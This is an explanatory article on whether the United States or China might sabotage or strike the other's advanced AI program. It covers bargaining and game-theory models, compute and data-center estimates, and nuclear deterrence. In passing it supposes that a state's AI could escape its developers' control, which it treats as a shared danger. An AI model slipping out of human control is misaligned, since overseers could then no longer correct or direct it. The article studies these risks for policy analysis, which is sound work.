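# Attacks between great powers aimed at destroying a rival's advanced AI

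## What would an attack on a rival's AI be aimed at?

An attack on a rival's advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is an act of sabotage, a cyberattack or an armed strike by one state to stop or slow another's development of AI. Some strategists expect AI to become capable enough to decide which state dominates the others, and they ask whether a state that expected to lose would use force to prevent that. The debate centers on the United States and China, which are far ahead of all other countries in *Geopolitics of AI*, a running survey by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress.

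### AGI, ASI and automated AI research

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (edited by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the US research organization RAND, says most definitions also require a degree of autonomy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Those tasks would include military strategy and scientific research.

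As of December 2026, nobody has built ASI. AGI was still a forecast in August, when the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). The leading public model is Claude Fable 5.2, from the US company Anthropic. It scores 65 on an index that combines many tests, against 47 for the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware). Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

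Strategists worry about a lead as short as seven months mainly because of automated AI research, in which AI systems develop better AI. They write the code, run the experiments and help train a successor, which then does the same work faster. MiniMax, a Chinese company, has already had a model help with its own training, and CNAS (2026) warned in June that AI-enabled research engineering was nearing the point where it could speed up AI development. If each round shortens the next, a lead of months could grow into a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder can impose its will on all rivals and keep that position.

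### The parts of a national AI capability

A country's AI capability consists of chips and the factories that make them, data centers, electric power, trained models, the methods behind those models, and researchers. How much an attacker could gain by hitting any of these depends on how concentrated it is, whether the victim has copies, and how long it would take to replace.

Chip factories are the most concentrated part. Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all cutting-edge AI chips, Taipei Times (2026) reported. In July 2026 TSMC raised its planned US investment to $265 billion, for 12 advanced chip and packaging plants, according to the Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). When the plan stood at $165 billion, the Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, wrote that most advanced chips would still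 come from Taiwan for the foreseeable future because the island has the suppliers and skilled workers.

China's difficulty making AI chips under US export controls suggests that replacing this capacity would take years. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power in 2026 as its American competitor Nvidia, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. But a Chinese attack on the Taiwanese factories would also damage China, because they supply both countries. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in chip supply.

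Chips already in use are easier to replace, as long as the factories keep running. New computing capacity is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If that pace holds, the factories add as much compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models, in nine months as the whole world had at the start. A rich state with access to the market could therefore replace even heavy losses fairly soon by outbidding other buyers. China would find this harder, since smuggled chips made up roughly a third of its compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate.

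The size of the American lead in compute depends on what one counts. Epoch AI calculates from customs records that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, a ratio of about seven to one. Rodriguez, in *China's AI runs on American chips*, puts the ratio at roughly 16 to one. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report on work by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, gives the same 16-to-one ratio, but only for compute used to train AI. The institute puts China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, of which about 1 million are in foreign data centers and reach Chinese users through cloud services. An attacker could not destroy the foreign share by striking China. The United States could more simply restrict the rentals, and its Commerce Department has already tightened the rules on them,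 Tom's Hardware reported.

### Data centers and electric power

Data centers are the easiest part of an AI program for outsiders to see. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data center by that measure. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains that the analysts used satellite images to count and measure the cooling units, inferred from the heat these could remove how much electricity the computers could draw, and then estimated the number of chips from Huawei's sales. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* and *Colossus 2* (both 2026).

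| | Huawei Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity (H100-equivalents) | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| Power for computing equipment | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| Cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion |
| Projected capacity | 141,000 (early 2028) | 1,824,000 (early 2027) |
| Chips | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | Nvidia B200 and B300 |

These figures are estimates, and the power figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). It ranks Colossus 2 second by power, behind a campus that Anthropic and Amazon run. Epoch AI reports that the record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so the estimates also go out of date quickly.

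Even the largest data centers hold a small share of all AI compute. The smuggled chips, equivalent to 660,000 H100s, made up about 3 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which implies a stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 equals about 5 percent of that, and a smaller share of today's stock. Horinger holds less than 2 percent of the compute that the Institute for Progress credits to China. Ownership is more concentrated, but the largest owners spread their compute over many sites. Epoch AI found that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

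How fast a country could rebuild varies a good deal. At Colossus 2, where a building already stood, the first cluster of chips started running about eight months after land was cleared. Buildings at Horinger have each taken about two years to come into full use. Epoch AI notes that organizations other than the leading AI developers hold much of the world's AI compute, so a government in a hurry might reassign some of those chips to its most important project instead of waiting for construction.

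Electric power comes from many plants. China has the advantage here, having added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, ten times the American figure, according to SAN's *The US is winning the AI race*. But Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese AI is limited by advanced chips and memory, which extra electricity cannot replace. Horinger, for example, has 18 percent of the power of Colossus 2 but only 7 percent of the computing capacity, because Horinger's chips do less work per watt. In the United States, power is the scarcer input, though developers can add some quickly. The owner of Colossus 2 installed its own gas turbines within months.

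### Models, methods and people

Bombs would do much less damage to the rest of an AI program. Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are stored in a computer file. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, and an owner can cheaply store copies in several places. As Rodriguez points out, most leading Chinese AI companies publish the weights of their best models for anyone to download. Destroying a company's own copies of those models would achieve little.

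A rival can also copy much of what a model can do without obtaining its weights. Toner (2026) explained to the US Senate that distillation means prompting one model and training another on its outputs. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. The article also cites a finding by Anthropic that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from Anthropic's models in five months. Anthropic says its countermeasures have since cut this collection by 90 to 99 percent, but it does not expect them to work indefinitely.

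Algorithms, the methods developers use to design and train models, leak through blog posts, espionage and ordinary conversation. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that all this copying saves China about seven months: Chinese AI is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work. Sabotage that set American AI back by half a year could erase most of the American lead on paper. But China would also lose half a year of new American models to learn from, so the real gap might close by much less.

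Researchers are the part of an AI program that no one can copy and that takes longest to train. The rivals also draw on overlapping pools of them. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, the Hindustan Times reports, and many of them work in America, where they make up 35.7 percent of the top researchers by Qian's figures. If AI research were automated, an attacker would have more reason to target chips and less to target people. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that capable AI agents turn capital into labor, so a nation's power comes to depend on how good its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them on.

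### Preventive, preemptive and wartime attacks

A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, whereas a preemptive attack is a response to the belief that the rival is about to strike. Most of the attacks on ASI projects that strategists discuss would be preventive, because the attacker would fear what the rival could do with a finished system. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two nuclear precedents. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. The distinction is less clear if a state believes that its rival will complete a new AI system and use it to disarm the state within days. Even then, the attacker would be acting on a guess about the future rather than on visible military preparations.

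Armies may also attack AI facilities in a war about something else, because the facilities serve the enemy's forces or economy, as in the strikes on data centers in the Gulf in 2026. A war over Taiwan could wreck the world's supply of AI chips even if neither side was thinking about superintelligence. Such cases are good evidence of how well the buildings withstand attack, but much weaker evidence of whether a state would start a war over AI.

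### Nuclear weapons in the background

The stakes are high because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. Second-strike capability is the ability to answer a nuclear first strike with unacceptable damage. A state gets it by putting some of its weapons where an enemy cannot reliably find them, above all on submarines and mobile launchers. If one country fires first and destroys most of the other's missiles, the few that survive can still ruin the attacker's cities, so the attacker gains nothing. When both sides have this capability, the result is mutual assured destruction (MAD), and neither has a sane reason to strike first.

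Mutual assured destruction (MAD) bears on attacks against AI because bombing a nuclear power's data centers leaves its missiles intact, and the attacker has to guess how it will respond. Part of the fear of artificial superintelligence (ASI) is that it might end MAD, for instance by revealing where submarines hide or making missile defense work. Hendrycks and colleagues borrowed the name for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), their proposal that rivals deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage.

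### What kinds of evidence exist

No great power is known to have attacked another's AI program to prevent superintelligence, so the evidence is indirect. Bargaining theory and game models can show when an attack would make sense for a rational state, but their results depend on their assumptions. War games have real people make the decisions, but under invented conditions and without real consequences. Past attacks on nuclear programs have known results, but their targets were harder to copy than software. The Gulf strikes involved real data centers but had a different motive. CNAS describes its method as "informed speculation" and recommends that the US government run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

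## Why might a state attack rather than let a rival get ahead?

A state might attack because it expects to become much weaker than its rival and doubts that the rival will treat it well afterwards. Political scientists worked out this reasoning long before anyone applied it to AI. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gave a classic account of it, and Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that several seemingly different causes of war follow the same pattern.

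### Why a bargain usually beats war

Fearon finds war puzzling because it kills people and destroys property, leaving whatever two states are fighting over worth less at the end than at the start. If they agreed beforehand on roughly the division a war would produce, they could share what the fighting would have destroyed. Anyone explaining a war between rational states therefore has to show why they could not make such a deal, not just that each side expected to gain from fighting.

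Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy a fifth of the prize. Each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting, so both prefer any division that gives each at least 0.4. Powell shows that the range of acceptable deals is always as wide as the share that war would destroy. An uneven balance of power shifts this range but does not narrow it. A state with only a 10 percent chance of winning can expect 0.08 from war and should settle for little more than that.

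Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational states still fight, and one is private information. Each state knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and it has reason to bluff or conceal. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, the Japanese could not persuade the Russians that their forces were good simply by saying so, and explaining how they planned to win might have ruined the plan. A government with a secret AI program would face a similar problem, since proving how good its models were could help a rival copy or sabotage them.

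The other reason is a commitment problem, in which both states would gain from a bargain but at least one cannot bind itself to keep it. Fearon also considers disputes over things that cannot be divided, as a monopoly on superintelligence might seem to be, but states can usually add side payments or trade one issue against another. Powell argues that even when the prize is indivisible, some agreement would still be better for both states than war, and the problem is again that they cannot commit to it.

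### The promise a rising state cannot make

If a state expects its rival to pull far ahead in AI, the rival would gladly offer concessions, including generous treatment in the future, to avoid war while the state can still do it serious harm. But most of those concessions would come due after the rival had become stronger, when it would have little reason left to make them and no world government could force it to. The declining state can foresee this, so it gives the rival's promises little weight.

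Fearon concludes that a declining state may fear the peace it will later have to accept, even if it does not expect to be attacked. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq would not have invaded the United States even if it had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, but control of so much oil would have given it great leverage over American policy. Better intelligence would not remove this problem, because it arises even when both sides agree on who is stronger now and who will be stronger later. Fearon thinks such motives are common, and cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

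### When a declining state attacks

Fearon's bargaining model, combined with Powell's measure of destruction, gives an exact condition for attack. Suppose the prize is worth 1 each year, and war destroys a share d of it. The declining state has a chance p of winning a war now and a chance q of winning one in any later year. A benefit next year counts for δ times the same benefit today, so if δ = 0.9, a prize of 1 every year forever is worth 1/(1 − δ) = 10.

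If the state fights now, it has probability p of winning everything the war doesn't destroy. Its expected payoff is p(1 − d)/(1 − δ), where d is the share destroyed and δ is the discount factor for future payoffs.

If the state waits, the rival can give it at most the whole prize this year, worth 1. From next year, the rival will offer only enough to keep the state from fighting, which is the value of a war the state would win with probability q. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + δq(1 − d)/(1 − δ), where δ is how much the state values next year relative to this year and d is the share of the prize that war destroys.

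The state attacks if fighting is worth more than waiting. Multiplying both payoffs by 1 − δ and rearranging gives:

(p − δq)(1 − d) > 1 − δ

The left side measures how much the state loses by letting its chance of victory decline, after allowing for the damage of war. The right side is the most the rival can give the state before the balance shifts. The table below uses p = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, so the left side has to exceed 0.1 for the state to attack.

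| | q | d | Value of attacking | Best value of waiting | Left side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large shift, limited damage | 0.1 | 0.2 | 4.00 | 1.72 | 0.328 | Attack |
| Small shift, limited damage | 0.45 | 0.2 | 4.00 | 4.24 | 0.076 | Peace |
| Large shift, ruinous damage | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.18 | 0.082 | Peace |

A large shift in power leads to war only if fighting leaves enough of the prize to be worth winning. A state whose chance of victory will fall to 0.1 does better by attacking unless war would destroy at least about 76 percent of the prize. If war would destroy only a fifth of the prize, a modest decline, to below about 0.42, is enough to cause an attack.

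The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. If the balance of power will shift in a month instead of a year, the rival has only a month to make concessions that could prevent an attack. A period of about a month corresponds to δ = 0.99, which lowers the right side of the condition to 0.01. For the small shift, the left side is then 0.044, which exceeds the right side, so the state attacks. Automated AI research could therefore make an attack more tempting even if it only speeds up the shift.

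These results also depend on which state has more bargaining power. In the version above, the rising state makes the offers and keeps all the savings from avoiding war. Powell instead lets the declining state make the offers, so it keeps the savings even after it has grown weak. Under that assumption, all three cases have the same outcomes as before, but peace is much easier to maintain. With the large shift, a war now has to destroy only about 24 percent of the prize to make attacking a mistake. How hard a state with superintelligence would bargain therefore deserves as much attention as how strong it would be.

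Powell finds the same mechanism in preemptive attacks, where the danger comes from letting the other side move first. Suppose each state would win with probability 0.7 if it struck first and 0.3 if the other did, and war again destroys a fifth of the prize. Each can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the prize by striking first, and no division can give both that much. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, each needs only 0.48, so a stable deal exists. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause a war by themselves, since even in July 1914 Europe's leaders did not reason that way. Fearon thinks these advantages more often make some other dispute harder to settle.

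### What the model leaves out

In the model, the winner of a war keeps the prize forever, but an attack on data centers or chip supplies would more likely delay a rival, who could rebuild. In the case of a large shift and limited damage, the declining state's military position is worth 0.4 of each year's prize before the shift and 0.08 after it. A one-year delay therefore gains it roughly 0.32 of one year's prize, while the total prize is worth ten times one year's. To gain much more, the state would have to keep attacking or use the time to catch up. But an attacker would lose much less through sabotage than through war, so even a small gain might justify sabotage if the victim did not retaliate.

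The share d also cannot reflect the full damage of a nuclear war, which could destroy far more than what the two states were disputing. A leader would have to guess how likely a limited strike was to lead to nuclear war, and a small change in that guess could reverse the decision. Leaders would also have to guess q, because nobody has seen how superintelligence affects a military balance. Fearon and Powell assume in these models that both sides know the odds.

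Other motives could also make an attack more likely. Powell points out that a government may fight because victory would help it stay in power, even if the country would do better with a settlement. He adds that even without a shift in power, a state may go to war because it decides that trying to eliminate a threat is cheaper than arming against it forever. An AI race that took a growing share of national income every year could push a government toward that view.

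The model also leaves out the possibility that a rising state could reduce the shift in power, for instance by sharing its technology. Unlike a promise of good behavior, sharing would be hard to undo once the weaker state had the technology.

### How likely is a preventive attack over AGI?

Burdette and Demelash (2025) apply this kind of reasoning to AGI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They consider three scenarios and judge that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research: the expected shift in the balance of power, how well preventive action would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

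Burdette and Demelash think a shift in the balance of power is most likely to lead to an attack if leaders believe that AGI will rapidly bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and that the first country to get it will keep its lead. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a country that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to risk an attack. China has so far followed American models within months, which suggests that a lead would not last at present, although fast automated research could change that.

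To be effective, an attack has to prevent the attacker's decline relative to its rival, or at least delay it long enough to matter. The two researchers therefore recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centers, so that development does not depend on a few vulnerable sites. This advice assumes that AGI requires very large amounts of compute. If a better algorithm turned out to be enough, an attacker would have even less to gain from bombing data centers, but hardening them would not help the defender much either.

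The third variable, cost, matters a great deal between nuclear powers. Burdette and Demelash think leaders might take the risk if they believed they could avoid escalation to a general war. A war that destroyed their country would bring about the fate the attack was meant to prevent. In the bargaining model, leaders would have to believe d was small even though their rival had nuclear weapons.

The perceived inevitability of conflict covers both war and extreme demands that a rival might make once it was stronger. A government can accept being second if it expects tolerable treatment, but not if it believes its enemies are committed to destroying it. In that case, it may reason that fighting now is better than fighting later. The framework is more realistic on this point than the formal model, which assumes that the stronger side will demand as much as it can get.

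Burdette and Demelash consider an attack unlikely because leaders would have to expect a decisive and irreversible shift in power, expect the rival to exploit it ruthlessly, and believe that they could stop it by force and keep the fighting limited. If they doubted any of these, attacking would look much worse. But the beliefs may well arise together, since a leader who becomes convinced that AGI will give its owner decisive military power will probably also worry more about what the owner will do with it.

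Clark concludes that advisers who tell leaders how powerful AI may become could make those leaders more likely to attack. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) offers some support. It describes an exercise in which participants played US officials responding to a supposed AGI. Those who thought the AGI gave a first-mover advantage recommended more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. The exercise does not show, however, that real leaders would order an attack on a nuclear power.

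In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the RAND researcher Karl Mueller argues that fear of a disarming strike could lead to preventive action even if such a strike were technically impossible. In the same volume, Fearon doubts that AGI would end mutual nuclear vulnerability. If he is right, the shift in power would be smaller than a frightened government might assume.

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that uncertainty about what AGI will do might strengthen the pressure to act early, but might also discourage leaders from running great risks against a danger they cannot measure. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* starts from the same theory by Fearon as Burdette and Demelash but is more pessimistic, arguing that commitment problems create a significant risk of war in the period before one state develops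 ASI. The theory alone cannot settle this disagreement, because the risk depends on how large and how fast a shift in power leaders expect and how much they think they would lose in a war.

### The AGI race as a prisoner's dilemma

The bargaining model takes the shift in power as given. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, ask why two countries would race to bring it about. In their model, each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that spends less effort on reducing risk. One country will develop AGI and receive a payoff of A, and the other will receive a smaller payoff, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Acceleration by either country reduces both countries' payoffs by c, to account for risks such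 as losing control of the AI.

The table shows the payoff to one country, first in general and then for the illustrative values A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25.

| Choices | Payoff | If c = 1 | If c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | (A + B)/2 | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates, the rival does not | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 7 | 5 |
| The rival accelerates, it does not | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 3 | 1 |
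| Both accelerate | (A + B)/2 − c | 5 | 3 |

With c = 1, a country does better by accelerating whatever the other does (7 instead of 6 if the other holds back, 5 instead of 3 if it accelerates). Both therefore accelerate and get 5, although both would get 6 if they held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. With c = 3, a country no longer gains by accelerating alone, so mutual restraint is stable if each trusts the other to hold back. Mutual acceleration is also stable, so the countries have to coordinate on restraint.

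This result depends heavily on the assumption that the cost c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Once the rival has accelerated, that cost has already been incurred, so joining in always looks worthwhile. Suppose instead that a second racer adds another 3 to the cost for everyone. With c = 1, both countries now get 2 if both accelerate, while one that holds back gets 3. Each wants to race only if the other does not. This is a game of chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a cost that rises with the number of racers would change the game, and that they assume equal payoffs and shared perceptions for the two countries.

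In a version with many rounds, AGI may arrive in any of them, and until it does the countries earn smaller returns from AI. Let s be the probability that a round passes without AGI. If each country sticks to one pace throughout, mutual restraint is stable when the interim return from joint restraint exceeds the interim return from accelerating alone by more than ((1 − s)/s) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c). With c = 1 in the example, the required difference is 0.11 when s is 0.9 and 1 when s is 0.5, so restraint becomes harder to maintain as AGI seems more imminent. It is also doubtful that restraint would pay better than racing in the meantime, given how much companies now earn from having the best model.

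Abraham and colleagues do not include an option to attack, but one is easy to add. In the example, a country that has fallen behind has a 25 percent chance of winning. Sabotage that brought it back to 50 percent would be worth 0.25 × (10 − 2) = 2, the same as the advantage of accelerating when the rival has accelerated. A government could see the two as substitutes and choose whichever had fewer drawbacks. A large gap between the payoffs of winning and losing therefore gives countries a reason to attack as well as to race.

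### When both sides sabotage

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the rivalry between the United States and China as a game in which each can sabotage the other. Cooperation would produce the most economic growth, yet in the basic version, which they play once, both choose sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that might follow from an AGI breakthrough, repeated play, and preemptive strikes, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. In the last version, shared dangers such as misuse or loss of control of AI build up over time and can give the two countries a reason to cooperate against proliferation.

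The result of the basic game follows from the order of the payoffs. In any prisoner's dilemma of this kind, a country does best if only it commits sabotage, next best if neither does, worse if both do, and worst if only its rival does. If those outcomes are worth, for example, 4, 3, 1 and 0 points, sabotage gains a country one point whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). But if an attacker also loses more than one point to retaliation or sanctions, sabotage leaves it worse off in both cases, and mutual restraint becomes the equilibrium. If the victim could identify the attacker only half the time, the penalty would have to be more than two points.

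Root's game therefore shows what happens if sabotage is worthwhile, but whether it is worthwhile depends on the losses one assumes. Estimating those losses requires outside evidence on how much damage sabotage does, how often victims can trace it, and how they respond.

Root finds that repeated interaction makes matters worse, whereas Abraham and colleagues find that it can help. In an ordinary repeated game, countries cooperate because each can punish the other tomorrow for cheating today, which works only if the victim will still be able to punish. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers, each of whom would like to shoot the other in the back. However long they expect to live as neighbors, the threat of future punishment protects neither of them, because a dead man cannot retaliate. A single act of sabotage would not normally eliminate a great power, so repetition could restrain ordinary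 sabotage. It would be a much weaker restraint if one side expected the next breakthrough to leave the other permanently helpless.

### Three motives for an attack

A government might attack a rival's AI because it fears domination by the rival, because it fears that the rival will lose control of its AI, or because it already leads and wants to keep its monopoly. An attacker would choose different targets and timing depending on its motive, and a concession that removes one motive may leave the others in place.

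The bargaining model describes fear of domination better than it does the other motives. The attacker is behind, or expects to be, and must act before the rival finishes. This fear is part of the reasoning behind MAIM, the deterrence regime that Hendrycks and colleagues propose. Since the attacker objects to the rival's power, not the technology itself, it would continue its own program and might prefer stealing the rival's model to destroying it. A credible way to share the benefits or limit the lead could remove its reason to attack.

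A state might also attack because it fears that its rival will lose control of its AI. The rival would suffer from such an accident too, so both states want to prevent it and disagree mainly about how large the danger is. A government could have this fear even if it expected the rival to treat it generously, or was itself ahead in the race. Miles Brundage, who contributed to the same RAND collection as Mueller and Fearon, argues that fierce competition leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety, so a state rushing to catch up might be the more dangerous developer. Sharing safety methods or letting outsiders inspect a project could ease this fear, but it would not reassure a country that feared domination by an AI that worked perfectly.

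In the model by Abraham and colleagues, the shared risk remains as long as either country accelerates. A state that sabotaged its rival and then raced ahead would not remove the danger, so its claim to be acting for everyone's safety would be hard to believe. The claim would be more convincing if the state offered to stop its own work on the same terms.

To preserve its monopoly, a country that already has AGI would attack a rival that was about to catch up. Burdette and Demelash judge this more likely than an attack to stop a monopoly from forming. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a retitled version of their paper, repeats the finding but applies it to preventive attacks in general, rather than to preventive war as in the earlier abstract.

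In the bargaining model, the size of the shift alone does not produce this ordering. Suppose the leader's chance of winning a war would fall from 0.9 to 0.5 as the rival caught up, with δ again at 0.9. If war destroyed a fifth of the prize, the left side of the condition would be 0.36, only slightly above the laggard's 0.328 in the table. If war destroyed four fifths, it would be 0.09, and the leader would also keep the peace. The leader would be clearly more likely to attack only if AGI made an attack less damaging to the leader, for example by improving its cyberweapons or its defenses against retaliation. The leader would also have seen what AGI can do, whereas a laggard would have to rely on a forecast when deciding whether to risk war.

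The history of nuclear weapons suggests that a state in the lead would not necessarily attack to stop its rivals from catching up. The United States was the only country with the bomb from 1945 to 1949, and it did not attack the Soviet program, despite proposals such as Russell's. But a state that feared such an attack could not count on a rival with AGI to show the same restraint. It would have another reason to strike before the rival finished, since waiting would mean facing a stronger opponent that also wanted to stop it from ever catching up.

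## How large a military advantage could superintelligence give?

A preventive attack on a rival's AI program would be reckless unless the finished system could give the rival a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), a lasting ability to impose its will on all other states. By Pimpale's test in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a state has a DSA if it can disable every other country's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return.

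### What would count as decisive

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of superiority. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could project power widely and subdue its adversaries, but nuclear deterrence would still hold. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also overcome its adversaries' nuclear weapons, leaving those states at its mercy.

In the bargaining model, a declining state attacks only if its prospects after the shift in power are bad enough. A rival with subnuclear dominance might take its allies, markets and disputed territory, but the declining state could still threaten the rival's cities if its own survival were at stake. A strategic monopoly would remove that last protection. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani say that whether nuclear deterrence survives will shape the risks and stakes of the competition over AI. If it does, a leading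 state will still face firm limits on what it can impose on its nuclear-armed adversaries.

Some arguments for striking early assume that the leader would gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). In the game model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the first country to reach AGI dominates the second in every domain, so the second can expect almost nothing from waiting. If the second country kept a working nuclear force, it could expect much more from waiting, and much of the case for preemption would disappear.

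Even if a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) is possible, a state trying to stop a nuclear-armed rival from gaining one would have to attack before the rival has it, while the rival can still retaliate. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that a government might accept the risk of nuclear war if it saw the alternative as a threat to its existence as a sovereign state.

### Conventional war

Conventional superiority might be enough against a country without nuclear weapons, or in a dispute over territory for which a nuclear power would not risk its cities. Zachary Burdette and six other RAND researchers studied how AI could change such wars in a report dated January 22 (MIT Security Studies Program, 2026). They divided warfare into four competitions. The table gives their judgments, as reprinted in Homeland Security News Wire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions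 in Future Warfare*.

| Competition | What AI is expected to favor |
|---|---|
| Quantity or quality of weapons | Quantity |
| Hiding or finding | Neither for good: AI improves searching, but also deception |
| Centralized or decentralized command | A mixture of the two, as now |
| Cyberattack or cyberdefense | Defense, in the long term |

The judgment on quantity draws on the Lanchester square law, a model of combat from the time of the First World War. The law defines a force's strength as the quality of each unit times the square of the number of units. The number is squared because a larger force both fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. ScienceBlog's *Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes a battle from the study in which 300 autonomous fighters, each nine times as lethal as its opponents, meet 950 cheap drones. Their strengths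 are 9 × 300² = 810,000 and 950² = 902,500. By the same formula, the drones win with about 300 left.

The researchers took the ninefold advantage from a comparison of the German Me 262 jet and the American P-51D propeller fighter in 1945, and think it is about as large an edge as anyone could get over a sophisticated rival. They also estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58, so the price of 300 J-20s would buy about 1,400 robotic fighters.

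One comparison from 1945 is weak evidence about superintelligence. If ASI could design aircraft 100 times as lethal as the enemy's, the enemy would need ten times as many to match them. A country with ASI might also run its factories better, and so have both better aircraft and more of them. The finding is more useful for deciding which weapons to buy than for predicting which country would win.

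The researchers expect AI to help the side that is searching by combining satellite images, radar returns and intercepted signals much faster than human analysts do. But the side that is hiding can use AI to coordinate decoys and false radio traffic. For command, the researchers favor mission command, in which senior leaders set the goals and local units decide how to reach them. They don't expect AI to favor a single machine general or swarms that decide everything for themselves, because headquarters and the units at the front each know things that the other does not.

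Cyberattackers now have an advantage because they need to find only one flaw, while defenders have to protect everything. AI could narrow this gap by helping programmers remove flaws before releasing software. Some attackers will always get in, though, and an AI that guards a network is itself a target. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, expects AI to make cyberattack much more useful strategically, mainly by easing the shortage of human experts. Both views could be right if attackers improve first and better software comes later. A state hoping to disable its rival suddenly would be interested in the period before that software arrives.

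The RAND researchers advise the United States to plan for adversaries who adapt and not to count on an unassailable lead. Their judgments therefore apply better to a contest between two countries with good AI than to a contest where only one country has superintelligence.

In a 2025 chapter of the RAND collection, Fearon also expects AGI to bring conventional military gains. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine stop Russian advances, and the first country to use AGI well on the battlefield might similarly seize or hold disputed territory. Fearon guesses that once both sides had AGI, it would favor defenders, because attackers have to expose themselves to cross ground. A country that could find every intrusion in its own networks while disabling the enemy's communications and targeting would have a great advantage, at least briefly. Fearon does not know whether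 that is realistic.

### How ASI might undo nuclear deterrence

To escape nuclear retaliation, an attacker has to destroy the enemy's weapons before launch, prevent their launch, or intercept them in flight. Hendrycks and colleagues list several AI-designed superweapons that might help. Better detection could make the ocean "transparent", exposing submarines, and could pinpoint mobile launchers on land. An anti-missile system could intercept missiles that survived the first strike. AI could also generate elaborate deceptions that left the enemy unsure what was happening. Hendrycks and colleagues also allow for weapons that nobody has yet imagined.

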